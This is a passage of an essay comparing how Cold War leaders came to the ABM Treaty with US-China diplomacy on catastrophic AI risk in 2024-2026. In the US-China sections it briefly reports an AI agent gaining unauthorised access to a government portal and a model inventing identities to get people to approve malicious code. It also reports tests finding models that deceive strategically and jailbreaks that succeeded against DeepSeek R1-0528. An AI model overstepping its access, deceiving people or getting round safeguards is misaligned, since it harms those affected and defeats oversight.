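The strike from the first section, in which a country owns 1,000 warheads and 80 percent of them work, illustrates his argument. Suppose its rival builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads. If the country fires first, 700 of its 800 working warheads still get through. But if the rival fires first and destroys 95 percent of the force, the country has only 40 working warheads left to fire back, and the defence stops them all. The defence therefore increases the advantage of shooting first in a crisis. It also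 drives up the number of weapons, because the victim would need to own 3,000 warheads to get 20 through after such an attack, compared with 500 if the rival had no defence.

Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June 1967 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Read later compiled their remarks on missiles in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Johnson complained that Moscow had agreed to talks three months earlier and then gone silent. Kosygin replied that the root of the trouble was offensive weapons, which had grown "beyond reason". At lunch on the 23rd McNamara urged limits on both kinds. (The National Security Archive dates this talk to the 25th and describes Kosygin as bemused.) Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans would consider offence and defence together. McNamara had just proposed that, but Kosygin seems not to have believed him. He accused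 the Americans of a "commercial approach", and in the afternoon he was still shocked that McNamara had once argued for offensive weapons because they were cheaper. According to Time, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said more plainly at lunch that the Soviet Union needed a defence against American missiles.

Two days later Johnson tried again, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows both men worrying about money. Kosygin had to present a three-year budget in Moscow, and officials who came to him for funds went away feeling misunderstood. Johnson said he had tripled annual spending on education and on health, from $4 billion to $12 billion each, and wanted to cut the military budget if the Soviet Union would do the same. He asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin said that discussing budget cuts could only be "academic" while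 the United States was spending more than $20 billion on the war in Vietnam.

Kosygin's stated reasons cannot have been his only ones. Johnson had already told him on the 23rd that the talks would cover offensive weapons, but Kosygin repeated his objection on the 25th. The war in Vietnam was still going on in May 1972, and Brezhnev received Nixon at the Moscow summit that month even though Nixon had ordered the mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, two weeks earlier.

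| Possible cause | June 1967 | May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet land-based missile launchers | Fewer than the American total | 1,618, against 1,054 American |
| American missile defence | Johnson was holding back | Two sites authorised, Congress wary of more |
| Soviet missile defence | Moscow system under construction | Moscow system, smaller than planned |
| Soviet scientists opposed to missile defence | Some, since 1964 | Some, after years of further meetings |
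| Satellites able to count launchers | In use | In use, with legal protection |
| Pressure on both budgets | Strong | Strong |

Satellites and tight budgets alone cannot explain the reversal, because both already existed when Kosygin refused. The scientists' influence cannot explain it alone either, unless it took several years to reach the leadership.

### Parity and a swap of positions

The largest change was in the number of Soviet missiles. In 1967 Kosygin was asked to limit defences while his country was behind in offence, and an agreement might have made that inferiority permanent. A year later his government accepted talks. A 1968 news commentary, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), credited McNamara with the breakthrough, though its headline points to parity as the cause. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Soviet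 leaders wanted to turn their growing power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige". Brezhnev demanded "coequal security" with the United States, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, and a treaty between equals would be public proof of it.

The State Department's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968* lists preparations for the talks up to 19 August. The following night Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson gave up his plan to meet Kosygin. The SALT negotiations did not open until November 1969, under Nixon.

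By then the two sides had exchanged positions. At Glassboro the Americans had been most anxious about defences, while Kosygin had insisted on including offensive weapons. In SALT, Soviet negotiators pressed for a treaty on defences, and the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles. Each government now wanted limits where it feared falling behind, Moscow in electronics and radar and Washington in the number of launchers. Persuasion alone would explain the new Soviet interest in limiting defences, but not why the Americans became so much more insistent on limiting offensive weapons.

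The deadlock lasted until 20 May 1971, when the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on defences with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. The resulting five-year agreement froze land-based launchers and capped submarine missile launchers at 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. The United States could go up to 710, and the Soviet Union up to 950, if they dismantled older launchers in exchange.

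Soviet engineers also had difficulties. They had planned 128 interceptors around Moscow but ended up with 64, at a time when the United States was learning to put several warheads on each missile. If Soviet leaders had concluded that no defence could cope with an attack by such missiles, they gave up little by signing the treaty. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of the scientists' influence, Rani finds it unclear from the evidence whether they had reached that conclusion.

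### Safeguard and the Senate

The American side is much better documented. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims that the treaty served. Some officials and activists wanted disarmament. Others wanted stability, a balance in which neither side gains by shooting first. A third group wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union and saw negotiation as a way to get one.

The officials who wanted an advantage controlled the Pentagon. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually make possible a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites to protect cities and missile forces against limited attacks. So when Packard admitted that spring that the country had no means of limiting damage, he was describing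 the balance in 1969, which he hoped to change.

In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote that saved it. Critics attacked the system's cost and doubted that it would work, and Cameron links their opposition to wider anger over Vietnam. The vote changed the Pentagon's interests, because if Congress would pay for only two sites, an agreement that limited the Soviet Union to two was better than none. By that autumn Laird and Packard were asking for strict limits on missile defence, as the State Department and the arms control agency had already done for other reasons. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet delegation immediately accepted the principle.

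Laird and Packard then regretted their offer. Senators debating the budget in the summer of 1970 seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile fields instead of cities. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The American delegation argued for this, then for two to one, while Soviet negotiators held to the equal numbers they had already accepted. The Pentagon's last idea was to put short-range interceptors, thousands in all, beside every American missile silo, while the Soviet Union kept only its defences around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused to propose it because they thought the Soviets would agree only to equality.

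The Pentagon got some of what it wanted in the treaty's details. Officials at the arms control agency had preferred to ban missile defences altogether, partly because any test would then be proof of cheating. Laird's side wanted to keep testing and accepted that this would make Soviet cheating harder to detect, so the treaty had to define permitted tests and radar power. It did not restrict research on new kinds of defence. It also allowed either party to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that both the Soviet delegates and the American advocates of stability had thought unnecessary.

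Nixon signed largely because Congress would not pay for the forces he would have preferred, which is close to what the domestic account predicts. He told Congress that the agreements had reduced "the causes of fear", but in private he shared many of his critics' doubts. According to Cameron, he said a few weeks before signing that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn, and complained that Americans no longer seemed to "give a damn". He was admitting, with regret, that his country was vulnerable.

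Cost was also a weaker motive than it looks. The administration continued work on a new missile, a new submarine and a new bomber, partly to win over the Pentagon and conservative voters. Congress had restrained one expensive system that many senators doubted would work, and the savings did not end the competition.

### The scientists

Before 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. That year, scientists from both blocs and from neutral countries began to meet at the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one. These meetings are an early example of Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk unofficially, often with their governments' knowledge.

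The American participants at Pugwash had already worked out the case against missile defence at home, and they set about persuading their Soviet colleagues. Rani, who draws mainly on Evangelista's research, finds strong evidence that they succeeded with at least one important person, the head of the Soviet delegation. He was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, according to two Americans who met him before and after. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, two senior physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped to persuade the Soviet government.

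Soviet scientists had good reasons to resist the American view, which required them to believe that a defensive system could be threatening. General Nikolai Talenskii wrote in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than to think that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. Nye quotes him as an example of new Soviet thinking, but a year earlier Talenskii had publicly argued for missile defence as a way to protect a peaceful country. He supported such systems out of the same horror at nuclear war that had led American scientists to oppose them.

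A smaller Soviet–American study group on arms control, which grew out of Pugwash, met in Moscow in December 1967, six months after Glassboro. The National Security Archive lists among the Americans Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who chaired the group, and Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner had also attended a discussion of missile defence with Johnson and McNamara, recorded in the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), so Soviet scientists who talked to him heard from someone who knew the argument inside the American government. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* records that Jeremy Stone, who later directed the Federation of American Scientists, travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

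It is hard to connect these conversations with Brezhnev. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional links to him, to Kosygin and to the commission on arms control, but Rani finds very little direct evidence that they used those links to argue against missile defences. Soviet officials did begin to repeat the American case, in public and in private. They may have believed it or used their counterparts' language to make a deal easier. In a memorandum he drafted in 1972, Millionshchikov traced six arms agreements, including the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals, but he had played a leading part in Pugwash himself. Kubbig (1998) calls the scientists icebreakers of the Cold War but also finds clear limits to what their meetings achieved.

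Rani thinks two accounts are about equally likely. In the first, Soviet technical advisers had all lost faith in missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits without hearing any argument about stability. In the second, which is Evangelista's view, officials still had high hopes for the technology, and the scientists' warnings persuaded them to accept limits. Rani still treats Pugwash as a probable success for Track II dialogue. That is a little generous, since Rani chose the case because it looked like one of Track II's greatest successes.

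### Counting from orbit

SALT avoided the arguments over inspection that had delayed the test ban, because neither side had to let inspectors in. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, and their pictures led to the sharp cut in estimates of Soviet missiles in September 1961. The Soviet Union had satellites too from 1962. Missile silos take many months to dig, and the large radars that a national missile defence needs take years to build. Both are easy to see from above, so a government that tried to break out of the treaty would give its rival a long warning.

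The ABM Treaty and the agreement on offensive missiles both referred discreetly to satellites as "national technical means of verification". Each party promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them. This gave each government the right to use a form of spying that both had once resented.

The limits of photography also affected the 1972 agreement, which limited launchers but not warheads. A photograph can show a silo, but not how many warheads its missile carries or how accurate they are. Another reason was that the Pentagon wanted the freedom to add warheads, and the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 independently aimed ones by 1977.

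### Too many causes at once

Between 1968 and 1971 the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles, its engineers struggled with their defences, the Senate turned against Safeguard and the scientists kept meeting. Any one of these may have been enough, or it may have taken several together. Cameron argues that both governments also wanted to preserve their dominance over restless allies and to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and that arms control served these aims as much as it served stability. Nixon also wanted a foreign policy success before his re-election campaign.

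Each explanation has trouble with some part of the record. The learning account needs evidence that Soviet leaders gave up a defence they still believed in, and nobody has found it. The domestic account explains Nixon's acceptance of the treaty very well but Brezhnev's much less well, because Brezhnev faced no opposition from a senate. It also overlaps with the learning account, since scientists helped to persuade senators that Safeguard would not work. Jervis's account explains why a full defence was out of reach, but not why the treaty ended when it did. In 2002 Russia could still destroy the United States, but American leaders no longer thought the restraint worth keeping and withdrew.

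These causes probably all contributed, but not equally. Large arsenals made national defence a poor investment, parity let Moscow negotiate without accepting an inferior position, and Congress determined the level of defence Washington would accept. The scientists' contribution may have been decisive or merely convenient, and only Soviet records of the advice Brezhnev received could show which.

### Six conditions

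The treaty and the earlier episodes together suggest six conditions that might move rivals from seeking superiority towards restraint. In the table, "necessary" means only that the result never occurred without the condition in this rivalry, because a history of two states cannot prove a general law.

| Condition | Grade | Supporting episode |
|---|---|---|
| A harm that leaders can picture | Necessary for private admission | Eisenhower's reaction to the war study of January 1956 |
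| No workable escape | Necessary for lasting restraint | The Pentagon's changes of mind about missile defence, 1969–71 |
| Parity | Helpful | Moscow's refusal in 1967 and acceptance of talks in 1968 |
| Trusted experts with access | Unproven | Pugwash, 1964–72 |
| A means of checking | Necessary for limits that hold | Satellites and the ABM Treaty |
| Leaders able to afford restraint at home | Helpful | The Senate vote of August 1969 |

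Leaders on both sides admitted their vulnerability after someone had described nuclear war to them in terms of cities destroyed and millions dead. But a vivid picture of nuclear war does not by itself produce restraint, since Khrushchev had one for years while he threatened his neighbours. The exercise that terrified Brezhnev cannot explain why his negotiators accepted low limits on missile defence, because it took place in 1972, two years after they had done so.

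Escape from the shared danger has to be physically impossible, and leaders also have to believe that it is. Laird and Packard supported strict limits when they thought Congress would refuse to pay for more, but withdrew that support within a year when the prospects for funding improved. Nixon could still sign the treaty, because escape only has to look impossible for now for a treaty to be signed. For restraint to last, leaders have to stop expecting to find an escape, and Reagan's hopes for a missile shield in 1983 show how a new technology can revive that expectation.

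Parity is not necessary, since the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963 while it was far behind. Kennedy also concluded that year that he could not strike first, although he had many more weapons. Parity mattered in 1972 for the narrower reason that an agreement to freeze forces also freezes the gap between them.

Experts have been better at persuading leaders that a danger exists than at changing what governments build. General Johnson's briefing in September 1963 led Kennedy to admit the danger clearly, but the war plan still included an option to strike first. The evidence that foreign experts had influence is even weaker, because it depends on conversations in Moscow that left almost no record.

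Two treaties signed in 1972 show the difference checking makes. In April, both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. It also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but American satellites found the site in 1983 and Moscow eventually agreed to tear it down. Checking matters less when a government chooses restraint alone, as with McNamara's ceiling of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

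The last condition is hard to assess, because any leader who showed restraint and stayed in office evidently met it. Cases where leaders were punished for restraint, or feared they would be, are more informative. Malenkov's rivals used his early warning about the end of civilisation against him. Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences, but he feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he needed Kosygin's agreement. Kosygin refused, and three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence.

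## What Washington and Beijing say and do about catastrophic AI risk

American and Chinese leaders reached four understandings about the dangers of AI between November 2024 and November 2026. Two were promises to keep people involved in certain military decisions, and the other two were promises to talk. None limits the AI systems that either country may build.

| Date and place | What the leaders undertook | Danger the wording clearly covers |
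|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | To keep human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Military accidents |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start talks between the governments on AI | None in particular |
| September 2026, Washington | To hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | None in particular |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | To keep people involved in major military actions, by the American account | Military accidents |

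The evidence is weaker than it is for the Cold War. Historians can compare what Kennedy and Khrushchev said in public with what they said in closed meetings. The record for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping consists of speeches, fact sheets, social media posts and readouts (the summaries that governments publish after a meeting), all written for an audience. These texts can prove acknowledgement, the third of the four levels, but they provide only second-hand evidence of private admission.

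What leaders will agree to also depends on which danger they have in mind. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen, Washington and Beijing could warn each other about the group without changing anything in their own laboratories. If an AI system that analyzes radar data flagged a satellite launch as an attack, an officer could check the alarm in a few minutes. But a government that feared building a system nobody could control would have to hold back its own most advanced work, which it is counting on to get ahead. Leaders can therefore agree about the terrorist threat and still refuse any limit on their own AI development.

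### Geneva and Lima

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two governments recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI. They first met in Geneva six months later, with modest results. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Chinese officials treated the meeting rather like earlier climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

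In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the talks that followed under Trump, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached up to then.

The Lima commitment is clear but narrow. It would rule out an automatic launch system like the Soviet Dead Hand, but it does not cover systems that inform a leader's decision. A president could fire missiles because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack without violating the commitment.

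The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025. The newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites a person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, and who recalled that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem very interested. In July 2025 Trump introduced his AI strategy by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. He was declaring superiority as an aim, much as Nixon had promised it before taking office.

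### Beijing, May 2026

The American attitude changed within a few weeks in the spring of 2026. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials from both countries quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. American officials attributed the discussions to alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking into computer systems. One senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had in many other areas.

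After the visit, China announced a new dialogue on AI. By July, several sources had told Reuters that the two governments would hold the first such talks of Trump's presidency in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, but had not yet fixed the dates (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The leaders had committed their governments to meet but had not settled what they would discuss. Specialists assessing the summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain.

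Trump and Xi also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that appears near the top of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The phrase is much vaguer here than in the nuclear arms talks. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, so they did not mean the same thing by the phrase. Because it covers the whole relationship, including tariffs, it is not a promise about weapons or AI.

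### The September agreement in two versions

The officials who prepared the September summit were mostly responsible for trade. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September for economic talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report on the meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains one short sentence on AI, after several on trade. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, in the Hürriyet Daily News, adds that the two teams discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Bessent and He are senior enough to raise a subject with their presidents, but an AI agreement that depends on them may suffer when a trade dispute flares up.

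Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the results late on the 25th, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, published its own English text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI. They differ in these places:

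| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump had come to dislike the term "AI" and has his own name for it, "super intelligence". The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to use the new name. If they did, China did not apply the agreement to its own publications. The State Council wrote "AI", as did Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and Chinese texts still used "AI" in November.

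The difference probably has no practical effect, because Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI as a whole, which gives the two versions the same scope. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any human, and under that definition Washington would have agreed to discuss only such systems. In any case, both governments promised only an exchange of views and a means of getting in touch.

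Neither text defines an "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Two events that ChinaTechNews describes show why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website in the same way, Washington could consider it the company's mistake and keep quiet, while Beijing might take it for an attack.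 If a laboratory briefly lost control of a system, the rival government would have good reason to want to know, but a call would reveal both a weakness and a capability, and neither text requires one.

Some observers have likened the channel to the Cold War hotline, which also did not limit any weapons. But the hotline's users knew from the Cuban missile crisis what it was for, while the AI channel has no settled purpose yet. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. That agreement may do more than the AI channel to prevent a military accident.

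### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent gave the fullest American statement on shared danger. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. Bessent touched on all three dangers but did not say how likely he thought any of them was.

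The leaders met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in the military use of AI. Reuters' report, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
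- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The three versions differ in what they forbid. Shooting down an incoming missile is a military decision, so the first version would forbid a ship's defences from doing it without a human. The other two would allow it, since one interception is hardly a major operation. None of the three defines "involved", which could cover both an officer with an hour to study a plan and one with four seconds to approve a target that a computer has chosen.

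The Chinese account does not mention this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but the report does not mention military operations. Beijing may have agreed and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something firmer. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it is much less secure until China confirms it.

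It is also unclear whether officials held the exchange both governments had promised for November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session between officials or a comparison of testing methods. The two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If so, it produced principles but no technical work.

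### What the American government says and does

In September 2026, prominent researchers and company heads warned that AI might kill everyone. Trump spent most of the month playing down the danger. He called the fears a hoax and a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. He told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Two days later, a few hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail.

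China's foreign ministry portrayed Trump very differently. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes at length from the ministry's readout of the talks, according to which Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more closely on it. The White House had not released its own account by the following morning. Trump may well have said something like this, but the words are a Chinese official's summary, and Beijing had an interest in making him sound agreeable. The readout is therefore much weaker evidence than the recording of Kennedy's briefing in September 1963.

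Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His words do not strictly rule out a treaty between two states, which would not need a global body, just as the ABM Treaty did not. Trump's wish to leave the technology alone comes closer to ruling one out. He held to that position in November, when he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

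The administration has nevertheless intervened at home. In June 2026 Trump signed an order meant, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to strengthen the country's defences against cyberattack and keep it the global leader in AI. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement.

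The government went further than the order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what result would make them object.

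The government was therefore willing to impose a real burden on an American company. Its use of export controls suggests that it was worried about misuse, because they govern which foreigners may obtain a technology and would do little about a system that escaped its developers' control.

In a second document from June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the president instructs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, while making sure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". This is a limited commitment about loss of control. It covers only the systems the government uses, not the far larger number that companies train and sell, and the government still intends to field its own systems as quickly as it can.

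### What the Chinese government says and does

Xi has been more consistent. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for systems to monitor the risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. At the White House in September 2026 he said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI development always under human control. In the talks that followed he proposed that the two countries work together to prevent AI's "misuse and abuse", and he raised human control again in Shenzhen.

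Those statements explicitly cover two of the three dangers, and "human control" could also cover military accidents. But "human control" can mean several things. A researcher might take it as a warning about systems that resist correction, while a party official might think first of keeping AI and its output under the party's authority. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" also describes equipment that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Xi has not said publicly which systems worry him or what would count as losing control of one.

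Chinese technical bodies have been more specific. In September 2025 a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It lists the risks of AI as including loss of control and helping people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and one of its principles is to prevent loss of control. Western safety researchers would recognise this description of the danger. However, the framework is guidance and does not oblige a Chinese company to stop training a model.

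The Chinese government also has reasons to favour cooperation that have little to do with catastrophe. Xi told Trump that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". China objects to American limits on the chips it can buy, and it would have a better case against them as a partner in safety. Soviet negotiators had a similar interest in defending mutual vulnerability in the 1980s. Governments with such interests may still believe what they say about the danger, but their statements alone are poor evidence that they do.

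In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that regulating the most advanced AI would require American cooperation with China. Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage, while Trump was saying that such warnings helped China. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington fears losing, they will treat American concern about safety as a sign of weakness.

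### The four levels, applied to AI

It is plausible that officials on both sides privately admit the danger, but this is poorly documented. The best sign is that they discussed an emergency channel before the Beijing summit, since officials who want one presumably fear an emergency. But the people who described the alarm to reporters were American, so their accounts are better evidence of Washington's fears than of Beijing's. The alarm was about a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software, which is mainly a danger of misuse. There is no public equivalent of Kennedy's exchange with General Johnson about striking first.

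There is no evidence that the United States has reached the second level, the belief that the danger will last, and Bessent's remarks suggest the opposite. On 10 November he spoke of shared risks. On 20 November he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If a lead protects the country, the danger comes from the rival and ends when the rival falls far enough behind. That may be a reasonable view of cyberattacks, but it does not apply to loss of control, because the leading laboratory is likely to meet that problem first. For China, a call to keep AI always under human control at least implies that the work of controlling it will never end, but Xi has presented control as something governments can achieve, rather than presenting the danger as a vulnerability they must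 live with.

Both governments have partly reached the third level. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes the leaders' comments of 24 September as their first joint response to warnings that AI could threaten humanity. That is generous to Trump, who said only that he wanted no change. Xi's statements and Bessent's speech are better evidence for placing the governments at this level. Both are what Heather Williams calls ambiguous acknowledgement, because neither man has said that the two countries are unavoidably exposed to the same catastrophe, and neither government has renounced superiority. The governments have gone furthest on military accidents, where Biden and Xi agreed on a definite rule for nuclear weapons. They agree that misuse is bad, but Washington counts Chinese models among its causes.

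The two governments have promised each other almost no restraint. The Lima statement forbids something that neither is known to have wanted, and the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text. The clearest act of restraint came in June 2026, when Washington kept two models off the market for 19 days. It acted alone and asked China for nothing in return, then let the company resume selling both models.

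## Four views on whether the United States and China can make the same shift

Specialists disagree about where the summit statements could lead. Some think Washington and Beijing are close to recognising a common danger and should negotiate over it now. Others want the United States to widen its lead first. A third group expects each government to make its own AI safe for its own reasons. A fourth approach, proposed in 2025, relies on threats of sabotage.

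### Recognition within reach

In January 2023, Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, wrote in support of limits on selling advanced chips to China. Early in 2026 he spent eight days in four Chinese cities promoting a book about Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. Friends who had served in the Biden administration had led him to expect that nobody in China cared about AI safety, but he told The Wire China, a news magazine, that people kept raising the subject before he did.

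Mallaby thinks deterrence could deal with the danger that the Chinese government might use AI against the United States, as it did with the Soviet Union. He considers it more likely that criminals or terrorists might get hold of powerful AI than that China would use it this way. To address the same problem with nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, although they distrusted each other.

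He worries most about open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Many of the best ones are Chinese. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, he describes a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI cut them off, which no company could have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers.

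Under the deal he has in mind, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow the most powerful ones to be released as open weights. He thinks other countries would have to follow, because none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. In return, he would consider loosening the chip controls, though he would not give them up in advance.

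Mallaby's evidence comes from about 30 conversations, and he does not claim to have surveyed the people who make decisions. The man who translated his book into Chinese warned him that elites were discussing safety, but that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything except accelerate. Many of the people Mallaby met were researchers or executives who had come to hear a foreign author talk about AI, so they were unusually likely to have thought about the risks.

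Christina Knight and Scott Singer offer firmer evidence in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would deceive people strategically. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer adds that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results were similar to his own company's. Singer concludes that recognition of the most extreme risks "is no longer one-sided". The tests show that Chinese researchers recognize these risks, but they are weaker evidence that the Politburo does.

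Americans have a practical reason to want better Chinese safeguards. Knight and Singer cite US government research that found R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting around its safeguards produced harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems.

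Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers without sharing what they find. Officials could compare ways of organising a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, without revealing which requests worked. They could also compare designs for laboratory studies of biological risk. In these studies, people with different levels of training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Some have an AI system's help and others have only the published literature, and researchers measure whether the AI makes people faster or more accurate.

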